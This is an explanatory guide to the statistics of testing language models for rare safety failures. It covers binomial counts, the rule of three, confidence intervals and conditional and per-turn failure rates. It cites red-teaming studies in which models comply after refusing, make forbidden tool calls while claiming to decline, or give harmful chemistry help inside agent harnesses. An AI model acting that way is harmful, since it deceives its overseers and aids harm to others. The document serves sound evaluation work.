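# Designing and reading experiments on rare failures of trained safety behaviour in language models

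## Why rare safety failures are hard to detect

A large language model is a program that produces text one short piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and so do agents, which can also search the web, edit files or send messages for a user. Developers train these models in stages. During pre-training, the model acquires broad knowledge, some of it dangerous. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the main post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely.

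Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model not to help with harm. Mostly it teaches refusal, a reply that declines the request. The Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave, has the model follow instructions from users and developers except in certain categories that call for refusal or for "safe completion", roughly an answer that keeps to the harmless part of what the user wanted. Developers also use adversarial training: they write attacks meant to get harmful help out of the model, then train it to withstand them. A failure is a response or action in which the trained safety behaviour did not hold. (Many papers call the same event a "success", meaning the attacker's.)

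Safety training shifts the probabilities of different answers, using whatever examples the developers had, so it can't guarantee a refusal. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that no training process can cover the long tail of situations in real use, and that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently somewhere new. So a model that refuses to write a fraudulent bank email in a fresh chat might write it an hour into a session of office work, when it has an email tool. A request's context is everything around it that may change the model's behaviour, including earlier turns, standing instructions from the developer, language and tools. A refusal persists if the model also gives it in the other context. Refusals don't always persist; for example, chatbots take harmful actions more readily in languages that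 are scarce in their training data.

### Why the same request can get different answers

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software then samples, which means it picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Unlikely tokens come up more often when a setting called temperature is higher, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token. Suppose that after some harmful request, 99.9% of the probability is on openings that lead to a refusal and 0.1% is on openings that lead to help. A tester who asks once will almost certainly see a refusal, but if people send the same request thousands of times, the unchanged model will help about once in every thousand tries.

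Testing at temperature 0 only partly avoids the problem of random variation between outputs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The texts differed because the server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This changes the rounding errors, which occasionally changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model outputs. A model that most people use at a higher temperature also needs to be tested at that temperature.

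Refusals vary in the same way. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four fairly small open models 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, across four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that initialise the random sampling). A second model labelled every answer as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. These figures overstate how often a model switches between refusing and doing real harm. Counting hedged, partial answers as refusals lowers the average from 24.9% to 11.4%. In the one model that Larsen broke down by topic, requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Some of the changes came from the labelling model, which occasionally gave different labels to identical texts.

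Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used fewer requests but sampled many more answers to each. They took 313 harmful requests, with no trick wording, and sampled 10,000 answers to each at temperature 1. When the software always chose the most probable token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 samples, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The increase is believable, but I would not rely on its exact size, because a labelling model that wrongly flagged just one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself mark about 63% of requests as having failed. Both models are also small. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) covers newer models from the Qwen 3.8 and Gemma 4 families, which also refused less often under ordinary sampling as the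 temperature rose.

### What a test of a few hundred requests misses

The expected number of failures is the number of requests times the failure rate. A model that fails on one in a million requests and handles a million requests a day, an example Angell and colleagues also use, therefore produces one failure a day on average. About 37% of days will have no failures, and about 26% will have two or more. A test of 300 requests on the same model has about a 0.03% chance of finding even one failure, so if 10,000 teams ran that test, about 9,997 would report a perfect score.

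| True failure rate | Expected failures in 300 trials | Chance of at least one in 300 trials | Expected failures a day at a million requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 95% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 | 26% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03 | 3% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 0.03% | 1 |

A million requests a day is modest. OpenAI alone has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each sent one request a day, a failure rate of one in a million would mean more than a thousand failures daily. Safety tests have not grown to match this volume. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of requests, compared with billions a day in use.

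The failure rate and the request volume have to describe the same stream of requests. Most requests are harmless. If one request in a thousand is harmful, and the model fails on one harmful request in a thousand, then its failure rate over all traffic is one in a million. A test of 300 requests sampled from all traffic would have a 0.03% chance of finding a failure. Using only harmful requests raises that chance to 26%, so about three in four such tests would still find none.

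### Counting failures

In an invented study, researchers test whether a model trained to refuse harmful requests still refuses them when it works with tools. They write 300 harmful requests in 30 families, each containing 10 close variants of one idea, such as a fraudulent bank email with different banks and wordings. They send each request to the model once in plain chat and once in a session where it can use tools, which gives 300 responses in each context.

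A trial is one chance for a failure to occur; here, one response. If every trial has the same probability *p* of failure, and the outcome of one trial tells nothing about the others, the number of failures in *n* trials follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly *k* failures is

P(*k*) = [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

The last two factors give the probability of one particular sequence with *k* failures, and the bracket counts how many such sequences there are. The average count is *np*. With a true rate of 1% and 300 trials, the average is 3, but individual studies vary widely. About 5% would find no failures, and about 8% would find six or more. Two teams could test the same model correctly, with one finding one failure and the other finding six.

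The model's weakest assumption is independence, meaning that the outcome of one trial gives no information about the outcome of another. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) treats every response as an independent trial but calls this a practical approximation, since responses may share disturbances on the server. Any such link makes the results look more certain than they are. Dependence within families is a more obvious problem. If the ten variants in each family always failed or held together, the 300 chat responses would carry only as much information as 30 independent ones. At a 1% failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures would then be 74% instead of 5%.

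Failure counts vary by chance, so a measured rate needs a range around it. A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method that would capture the true rate at least 95% of the time if the whole study were repeated many times. For 20 failures in 1,000 independent trials, the measured rate is 2% and the interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. The upper bound matters most for safety because it is the largest failure rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence level. Even with zero failures in *n* trials, the upper bound is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence.

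Researchers often have to make a decision based on a count of failures, and they can either raise a false alarm or miss a real effect. Suppose the developer already expects a failure rate of 1% in the tool-using session, and the researchers agree to raise an alarm if they count seven or more failures in 300 trials. If the rate really is 1%, they will raise a false alarm by chance about 3% of the time. If the rate has doubled to 2%, they will count seven or more failures only about 39% of the time and miss the increase the other 61%. The 39% is the study's power, which is the probability that it detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. Lowering the threshold to six would raise the power, but it would also raise the false alarm rate to about 8%. Running more independent trials can increase power and reduce false alarms at the same time.

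### Three questions that need different designs

One confirmed example shows that a failure can occur, but no number of refusals can rule it out. To find out whether a failure ever occurs, it therefore makes sense for researchers to search for one. They choose the requests they think most likely to break the model, sample each many times and follow up promising results. The share of failures they find is a poor guide to the failure rate in ordinary use, because they chose the requests to cause failures. A developer who must decide when to stop looking can accept a low probability of new kinds of failure instead of requiring proof that none will ever occur. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) computes an upper bound on the probability that the next session produces a kind of failure not yet seen, and testing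 stops when the bound falls below a chosen threshold. In its basic form, the method needs test sessions sampled from the mix of tasks the model will be given in use, which a search deliberately avoids.

To estimate how often a failure occurs, researchers have to choose requests by a rule, from a pool they can describe, and fix the settings beforehand. They also have to state which requests the rate covers. NIST's *New Report*, from the US standards institute, distinguishes performance on the fixed set of questions in a test from performance on the wider population of similar questions. An estimate for the wider population needs a wider interval, because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. An average rate can also hide differences between requests. If one model fails once in 10,000 tries on every harmful request, and another always answers one harmful request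 in 10,000 and always refuses the rest, their average failure rates are equal. But Jones and colleagues' "worst-query risk", the highest failure probability of any single request in a set, would be much higher for the second model, and anyone who finds the request it answers can use it every time.

To test whether a failure is more frequent in one context than in another, researchers need to use the same requests in both contexts and change as little else as possible. If the failure rate in chat comes from one set of requests and the rate in tool sessions from another, the comparison mixes the effect of the tools with the difference between the sets. The requests need not be typical of what users ask. Requests that the model almost always refuses in both contexts add very little to the comparison, so it can help to include many borderline ones, although this would make the set unsuitable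 for estimating the ordinary failure rate.

The hypothetical study is designed to compare contexts. It can also estimate the failure rate in each context, but only for requests like those in its 30 families. It is poor at finding rare failures because it samples only one response to each request per context, so a request that fails once in a thousand tries will nearly always look safe.

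## Choosing the contexts, the event and the unit to count

Before sending the first request, the researchers in the invented study have to decide which contexts to compare, which responses count as failures and what counts as one trial. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a measured failure rate as an estimate of a definite quantity, the estimand. The estimand depends on what counts as a failure, which harmful requests the study is about, the test conditions and how the results are combined. If two rates have different estimands, comparing them is little help in judging which model is safer, however many trials were run. Chouldechova and colleagues find that published comparisons of attacks on language models often make this kind of mistake, which is like comparing the two-year survival rate under a new medical treatment with the three-year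 rate under the old one.

### Which contexts to test

The contexts most worth testing are common in real use but unlike the short chats that make up most safety training, such as tool use and long conversations. Other candidates are the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the reasoning setting, the language and later fine-tuning (extra training for a new purpose).

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared refusals in chat with actions in tool sessions. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful, and tested five open models. Each request came in three versions: a plain chat, an ordinary tool session, and an adversarial tool session with added pressure or jailbreak-style wording. This gave 384 matched sets of three harmful prompts per model. In the tool sessions, they used fixed rules to check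 every tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as asking for protected health data or leaving out a required approval. The models refused 44% to 76% of the harmful requests in chat. Of the requests that a model had refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to a forbidden action in the ordinary tool session. The highest such rate in the study was 66%, for Qwen3-14B in the adversarial tool session.

It is less clear that the tools caused this. The chat prompts never mentioned tools, while the tool prompts told the model to use particular ones. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the wording therefore changed along with the tools. An extra condition that gives the unchanged chat prompts to a model with tools would help separate the two effects. The invented study does this by using identical requests in both contexts, but it may miss failures that only appear when a user names the tool to use.

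The system prompt needs the same care, because if it differs between the chat and the tool session, its effect could easily be mistaken for an effect of the tools. When Gupta and colleagues replaced a neutral system prompt with one containing a safety reminder, the share of chat refusals that turned into forbidden actions fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, varied the system prompt for six frontier models, from a safety reminder to encouragement to use tools. The share of interactions without a forbidden tool call changed by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and by 57 in the most sensitive one.

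Sometimes an experiment should test a model together with its harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools and memory and decides when to call it. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests, three times each, to four GPT models, both alone and inside each of five scientific agent harnesses. GPT-5.2 alone gave at least one harmful answer to 2% of the requests. Inside a harness called DrugAgent it did so for 72%, and inside another, STELLA, for 2%. A developer deciding whether to release DrugAgent with GPT-5.2 needs this comparison, although it doesn't show which part of DrugAgent is responsible for the increase. Such an increase doesn't always come from the harness's tools. Under an adaptive attack, GPT-5.5 gave harmful answers to 2% of the requests on its own, 56% inside a harness called Biomni, and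 60% inside Biomni with the tools switched off.

The effect of conversation length is hard to isolate for a similar reason. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the harmful goal, and a safety classifier labelled every reply. Depending on the model and the request, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe. At the model's 6th reply (turn 11, counting both speakers) the range was 38% to 61%, and at its 51st (turn 101) it was 15% to 44%. By the 51st reply the model has also faced fifty more messages of pressure and can see all its earlier concessions, so Salmani and Lewis don't attribute the decline to length alone. A control conversation of equal length, harmless until the last message, would show how much of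 the decline length can explain. The study shows that such a decline can happen, but two requests are too few to estimate how common it is.

### What counts as a failure

In a chat, any harm is in the text, but a model with tools can write that it must decline and make the forbidden call anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira counted this combination within single interactions and found 219 cases even under system prompts with a safety reminder, with at least one in every model. Scoring only the text would count all of them as refusals. Separate rates for refusals and forbidden calls don't show how often the two occur together. If a model refuses in 50% of interactions and makes a forbidden call in 40%, the overlap could be anywhere from 0% to 40% of interactions. A rate of zero for the combination doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a model that never refuses also scores zero.

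A rubric is the written rule for labelling each outcome. For the fraudulent bank email in the invented study, it could look like this:

| Label | What happens | Counts as a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines, or only explains how to recognise such emails | No |
| Partial help | It supplies a usable outline or opening, but no finished email | Decided in advance, with both versions reported |
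| Compliance | It writes or sends the email, with or without a warning | Yes |
| Indeterminate | The session crashes before the model can act | No outcome, reported separately |

*MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer, five-level version that separates open refusals from replies that avoid helping without declining. Its rubric counts harmful instructions as compliance even when they come with disclaimers.

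Whether partial help counts as a failure can matter more than any other line in the table. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, where the conversation escalated gradually, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 13% of runs if only full compliance counted and in 49% if partial compliance counted too. The effect was smaller in *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026), which gave eight models 500 fixed conversations. In each one, a user with a serious condition announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and then asks for medication guidance in three successive messages. Counting partial disclosures raised the share of conversations with a failure from 71.6% to 78.7%. Partial help is also the hardest label to apply. Two physicians labelled 1,200 of the replies, and 69 of their 94 disagreements involved it. Researchers who pick the boundary after seeing the results can therefore change the failure rate substantially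 without changing any data.

"Indeterminate" should mean that the trial broke, not that the judge was unsure. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way in a test of 13 models as tool-using agents, where 2% to 5% of each model's conversations were indeterminate. If the true failure rate is 1%, that many broken trials would outnumber the failures. Broken trials may also not be a random sample of all trials. Wang and colleagues could not get a label for 38 of 6,900 multi-turn runs because a content filter blocked the judge, and these runs were concentrated in the most extreme categories of harm.

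Counting every response that isn't a refusal as a failure, instead of using the rubric, can give very misleading results. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-6-Luna, asked directly and without a harness, refused 46.0% of the time and gave a harmful answer 2.7% of the time. Inside DrugAgent it refused only 8.7% of the time, but gave a harmful answer just 1.3% of the time. The refusal rates alone would suggest that DrugAgent made the model far less safe, yet the number of harmful answers barely changed (2 of 150 responses instead of 4). Most of the responses inside DrugAgent were neither refusals nor harmful answers. Some may have been incomplete or technically wrong, and some of the discrepancy may come from the measurement, since a keyword search detected the refusals while model judges assessed the harm.

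The two rates measure different things, so it makes sense to report both. The harmful-answer rate better reflects the harm a model does now, but a model that tries to help and gets the chemistry wrong will become unsafe once it gets better at chemistry. The same problem affects tool calls. Command R 7B, one of the models Gupta and colleagues tested, called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools on just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B, so its low failure rate partly reflects a general tendency to call tools less often. Testing a model on a few dozen harmless requests in the same context will show whether it can do the task it seems to be declining.

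### Four different failure rates

Suppose the researchers count only compliance as a failure and find 3 failures in chat and 9 in the tool session. Two requests fail in both contexts, and the model refuses in every other case. The same 600 responses then give three different results:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the new context | 9 of 300 | 3.0% |
| Difference between contexts | 9 of 300 minus 3 of 300 | 2.0 percentage points |
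| Failure rate given a refusal in chat | 7 of 297 | 2.4% |

The failure rate in tool sessions measures the risk there, whatever the model does in chat. Subtracting the chat failure rate from it gives the net change between the contexts. The tool-session failure rate among requests the model refused in chat measures how often a chat refusal will mislead a developer who has tested only chat. The model failed on one request in chat but refused it in the tool session, which lowers the difference but is left out of the conditional rate.

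A conditional rate leaves out every such improvement, so it can never be negative, even if the new context makes the model safer overall. It is also above zero when the new context has no effect. If every request had a 5% chance of failing in either context, independently each time, then about 5% of the requests refused in chat would fail in the tool session by chance. Running the same requests in chat a second time, called a null run, would measure this effect.

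Gupta and colleagues' main measure is a conditional rate of this kind, so it doesn't measure how much harm tools add. Command R 7B failed to refuse 33% of the harmful requests in chat but took a forbidden action on 11% of them in the ordinary tool session, yet its conditional rate was 10%. Subtracting 33% from 11% wouldn't measure the difference between contexts either, because "did not refuse" and "took a forbidden action" are different events. To estimate that difference, researchers need one definition of failure that applies in both contexts.

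The earlier refusal can also come from the same conversation. In BLINDSPOT, a simulated user pursues a forbidden goal over an average of 14.7 turns and adapts to each reply, using 22 types of attack in 35 scenarios, most of them set in workplaces. Asif and colleagues define the post-refusal failure rate as

post-refusal failure rate = (conversations with an initial refusal and a later unsafe completion) / (conversations with an initial refusal)

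An unsafe completion means that the agent carried out or enabled the forbidden action. Among adversarial conversations in which the model initially refused, the rate of unsafe completions was 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. Claude Opus 4.6 initially refused in 76% of the adversarial conversations and Mistral Large 3 in only 20%, so the 60% applies to only a fifth of Mistral's conversations. If there had been 200 conversations per model, that would be 24 failures out of 40, with a 95% confidence interval from about 43% to 75%.

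The broad contrast between the two models is more trustworthy than the exact figures. Asif and colleagues report that 6% of Claude Opus 4.6's adversarial conversations went from refusal to unsafe completion, but also that only 4% ended in unsafe completion. The two figures can't both be true of the same conversations. The figures for all three GPT-5.6 models have the same problem.

Conditional rates are also awkward for ranking models, because the denominator depends on each model's first replies. In Jamil and Schmitt's test, the first reply was safe in 418 of 500 conversations for Grok 4.3 but in only 219 for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama 4 Maverick gave unsafe guidance at some point in 90.6% of conversations, compared with 86.6% for DeepSeek v4 Pro. Among conversations with a safe first reply, Llama 4 Maverick's rate was the lower of the two, at 79.5% against 81.9%. This conditional rate leaves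 out the more than half of Llama 4 Maverick's conversations in which it failed at the first message. Publishing the numerator and denominator next to the overall rate lets readers see how many conversations were left out.

The fourth quantity is the failure rate per turn among conversations that are still safe. Statisticians call it the discrete-time hazard. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies it to models that users argue out of a correct answer, and the definition carries over directly to safety failures:

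*h*(*t*) = (conversations that first fail at turn *t*) / (conversations with no failure before turn *t*)

Jamil and Schmitt published counts for every possible sequence of labels, so readers can calculate the hazard from their data. Here a turn is one message from the user and the model's reply, and partial disclosures don't count as failures.

| Turn | Unsafe replies, of all 4,000 | Conversations still safe before the turn | First failures | Hazard |
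|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,054 (26.4%) | 4,000 | 1,054 | 26.4% |
| 2 | 2,521 (63.0%) | 2,946 | 1,585 | 53.8% |
| 3 | 2,122 (53.1%) | 1,361 | 225 | 16.5% |

At turn 3, more than half of all replies were unsafe, but of the conversations that had been safe until then, only about one in six failed. The other 1,897 unsafe replies came from conversations that had already failed. Multiplying the chances of staying safe at each turn, given no earlier failure, gives the share of conversations with no failure. This is 0.736 × 0.462 × 0.835 = 0.284, so 71.6% had at least one. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses this multiplication, known as the Kaplan–Meier estimator, for dialogues of up to ten turns. Its advantage is that a conversation that ends early without a failure still counts in the denominator for the turns it lasted.

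By turn 3, the conversations most likely to fail had already failed, and the remaining ones came disproportionately from the safer models, with 334 from Grok 4.3 and only 41 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The low hazard at that turn therefore doesn't mean that the models became more careful. Gemini 2.5 Pro's hazard at turn 3 was 66% (27 of 41), but this estimate is based on very few conversations. Measuring the hazard late in long conversations requires starting with far more conversations than are needed at the end.

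Salmani and Lewis's percentages are shares of all replies at a given turn, like the second column of the table. Their classifier kept scoring replies after the first unsafe one. A safe-response rate of 15% at turn 101 therefore doesn't mean that a conversation that had been safe until then had an 85% chance of failing at that turn.

### What one trial is

A trial can be a response, a request, a conversation or a whole campaign by one attacker. The right choice depends on where the tester starts afresh. If a tester sends 100 probes in one conversation and chooses each after reading the previous reply, the probes make up a single attempt to break the model, which either works or doesn't. The probes are not independent. The model sees the whole history, so an early concession can make later ones more likely, and the tester drops approaches that aren't working and pursues those that are. Asif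 and colleagues measured the effect of this adaptation. GPT-4o ended in unsafe completion in 11% of adversarial conversations when the simulated user could not see the agent's previous response, and in 22% when the user could. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 1% and 4%.

Suppose testers hold 20 such conversations, and each ends with a harmful answer to the hundredth probe. Only 1% of the 2,000 responses are failures, but an attacker willing to send 100 messages succeeds every time. Counting responses instead of conversations is just as serious an error when nothing fails. Treating 2,000 safe responses as independent trials gives an upper bound of about 0.15% on the failure rate. But the testers made only 20 separate attempts, so their results are compatible with an attacker succeeding in up to 14% of conversations.

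The numerator and the denominator also have to use the same unit. Jamil and Schmitt's 4,000 conversations contain 12,000 replies, of which 5,697 were unsafe, and these unsafe replies occurred in 2,864 conversations. So 47.5% of replies were unsafe, and 71.6% of conversations contained at least one unsafe reply. Dividing the 2,864 failed conversations by the 12,000 replies gives 23.9%, which looks plausible but is not the failure rate for either replies or conversations. Dividing the 5,697 unsafe replies by the 4,000 conversations gives 142%, which is easy to recognise as a mistake because a failure rate can't exceed 100%.

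A failure rate per conversation is hard to interpret without knowing how long the conversations were. In BLINDSPOT, GPT-4o's unsafe completion rate was 5% when the interaction stopped after one turn and 22% at full length. Similarly, the share of requests with at least one failure depends on how many responses are sampled for each request, and it can rank two systems differently from the rate per response. For one set of reworded requests, Lee and colleagues found that 26.7% of GPT-5.6-Luna's answers were harmful when the model ran on its own and 22.7% when it ran inside STELLA. But the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in three was higher inside STELLA, at 40% compared with 36% for the model alone, because the harmful answers were spread over more requests.

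Attempts can be linked even when they don't share a conversation. In Lee and colleagues' adaptive attack, a program rewrote each request based on the model's earlier responses, and the judges then assessed the three most promising attempts. Lee and colleagues counted each search as one trial, a success or not, rather than counting its three attempts separately, so 50 requests gave 50 trials. If a human tester applies lessons from one request to the next, the requests are linked too, and the tester's whole campaign becomes one trial.

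The same problem is harder to see in branching designs. Salmani and Lewis let both speakers give two alternative replies at every step up to turn 11, which produced 2,048 paths in each tree. All the paths in a tree start from one of just two opening replies, so they are far from independent. With ten trees for each model and request, each first-reply rate is based on only 20 replies, and a rate of 100% means that all 20 were safe.

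In the invented study, one response can count as one trial because every request starts a fresh session and nobody adapts the requests during the study. The trials are still linked, mainly because variants in the same family resemble each other.

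## How many trials one context needs, and what zero or a few failures show

If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance that any one trial goes by without a failure is 1 − *p*. For independent trials these chances multiply, so the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

P(no failures) = (1 − *p*)^*n*

Researchers can use this formula before a test to choose *n*, and after a test with no failures to find which values of *p* are still plausible.

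### Choosing the number of trials

Suppose the researchers in the invented study want a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in the tool session if the true failure rate there is 1%. The chance of seeing none must then be at most 5%, so 0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05. Solving for *n* gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07, so they need at least 299 trials, and their 300 requests are just enough.

| True failure rate | Trials for a 90% chance of at least one failure | Trials for a 95% chance |
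|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 |

Detecting a failure rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many trials, and most public test sets are too small to reliably detect rates far below 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) covers eight widely used test sets, the largest with 2,100 items. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, 2,100 independent trials would produce no failures 12% of the time. AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests, would produce none 59% of the time.

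These numbers are only for finding a failure in one context. Measuring the failure rate precisely, or showing that it differs between two contexts, takes many more trials.

### What zero failures rules out

Now suppose the researchers have run all 300 tool sessions and found no failures. If the true rate were 2%, a clean result like this would happen only 0.2% of the time, so 2% is hard to believe. If the true rate were 0.5%, it would happen 22% of the time, so 0.5% is entirely plausible. The usual convention draws the line where a clean result has a 5% chance. Writing *U* for the upper bound, (1 − *U*)^300 = 0.05, so

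*U* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

A perfect score on 300 harmful requests is therefore compatible with a model that helps with nearly one in every hundred.

This calculation has a well-known shortcut, the rule of three. The logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and for small *U* the logarithm of 1 − *U* is close to −*U*, so *nU* ≈ 2.996, or *U* ≈ 3/*n*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, credit the rule to Louis (1981) and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" (1983). The rule always gives a slightly higher bound than the exact formula: 1.00% against 0.99% with 300 trials, and 10% against 9.5% with 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for more than 30 cases.

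The 3 in the rule of three also assumes a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper end. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% at each end, which raises the constant to 3.7 and the upper limit for 0 failures in 300 trials to 1.22%. Bland's *Detecting a single event* uses two-sided limits and advises 350 clean cases to be fairly sure that a rate is below 1%. The exact number is 368, but the table behind this advice rounds 1.05% down to 1%. With zero failures the lower limit is 0 anyway, so a one-sided bound is reasonable if the researchers say they used one.

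As with any confidence interval, the 95% describes how the method performs over many repeated studies, not the probability that the true rate is below 0.99%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) makes this point about false alarms in software that detects AI-written text, and adds that a result of zero doesn't mean a repeat would also give zero. If the failure rate were 0.99%, the next 300 trials would contain about three failures on average.

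The bound also applies only to whatever the trials sampled. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled one prompt many times, so their bounds cover only that prompt. At a temperature of 0.7 they saw no harmful answers, and without any the lower limit stays at zero however many samples they take. At a temperature of 1.0 they found four, and the limits jumped with each one. Similarly, if only the last of the 300 trials in the invented study failed, the two-sided upper limit would jump from 1.23% to 1.84%.

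### Intervals for zero, one and three failures

Several methods turn a count of failures into a 95% interval. They give different intervals when the count is small, and two of the most common methods don't work at all when it is zero.

| Method | 0 failures in 300 | 1 failure in 300 | 3 failures in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.32% to 0.99% | −0.13% to 2.13% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.00% | 0% to 2.33% |
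| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0% to 1.22% | 0.01% to 1.84% | 0.21% to 2.89% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.26% | 0.06% to 1.86% | 0.34% to 2.90% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.01% to 1.22% | 0.08% to 1.84% | 0.36% to 2.88% |

The normal approximation is the textbook formula. With *f* for the measured failure rate, it is

*f* ± 1.96 × √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*)

The square root estimates from the data how much *f* would vary between repeated studies. If all 300 responses are refusals, *f* and the square root are both 0, so the interval has no width. With one or three failures, the interval has some width, but its lower limit is negative, which is impossible for a rate.

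The bootstrap fails for a similar reason. It draws 300 outcomes at random, with replacement, from the original 300, calculates the failure rate, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results. If the original sample contains no failures, every new sample also contains none, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% however many samples are drawn. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) warns about this problem and points to methods that avoid it, such as the empirical Bernstein interval. That method works for any score with fixed limits, including harm ratings from 0 to 1, but its intervals are wider than necessary for yes-or-no outcomes. For 0 failures in 300, its one-sided upper limit is about 2.9%, three times the exact limit.

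Simulations that cover a wide range of failure rates can make the normal approximation look better than it is for rare failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that with 100 questions, the approximation's nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. But the simulation drew true rates evenly from 0 to 1, so very few were close to zero. For a true failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, the interval contains the true rate only 80% of the time. It misses whenever researchers see no failures or one, which happens in about a fifth of studies. Nearly all of its misses make the model look safer than it is. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items, found bootstrap intervals overconfident nearly everywhere, and recommends Wilson's method for a single pass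 rate. Having more than 100 trials doesn't remove the problem, because the number of failures matters more here, and 300 trials at a 1% failure rate produce only three on average.

The exact 95% interval comes from the binomial distribution. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing this many failures or fewer is 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing this many or more is 2.5%. Collins's US Army Research Laboratory report *Binomial Distribution* (2010) derives both limits and shows how often the interval contains the true rate. For independent trials, that frequency is never below the stated confidence and is often above it, because failures come in whole numbers. With 300 trials and a true rate of 1%, the 95% interval contains the true rate 98.9% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues consider the method too cautious for this reason and prefer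 Wilson's or a Bayesian interval.

Wilson's method uses the same approximation as the textbook formula, but calculates the expected variation from each candidate failure rate instead of from the data. A candidate of 1% implies some variation even if the researchers saw no failures, so the interval doesn't collapse to a single point. Its coverage is closer to 95% on average (96.7% at a true rate of 1%), but has no guaranteed minimum. At a true rate of 0.058%, coverage drops to 84% because a single failure in 300 trials pushes the lower limit just above the true rate, making the model look more dangerous than it is.

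A safety claim rests on the upper limit, and Wilson's upper limits in the table are only slightly higher than the exact ones, so the choice of interval hardly matters. The exact interval is the better default because its coverage is guaranteed. The lower limits for a single failure differ more, from 0.008% to 0.08%, so one failure shows that the model can fail but gives very little information about how rarely it does.

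A 95% Bayesian interval can be read as having a 95% probability of containing the true rate. It requires a prior, a distribution describing what the researchers believed about the failure rate before the test. The uniform prior in the table treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *k* failures in *n* trials, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*), and the interval is its middle 95%. Bowyer and colleagues also like this approach because it extends to grouped questions, where they found no ready-made alternative that worked with little data.

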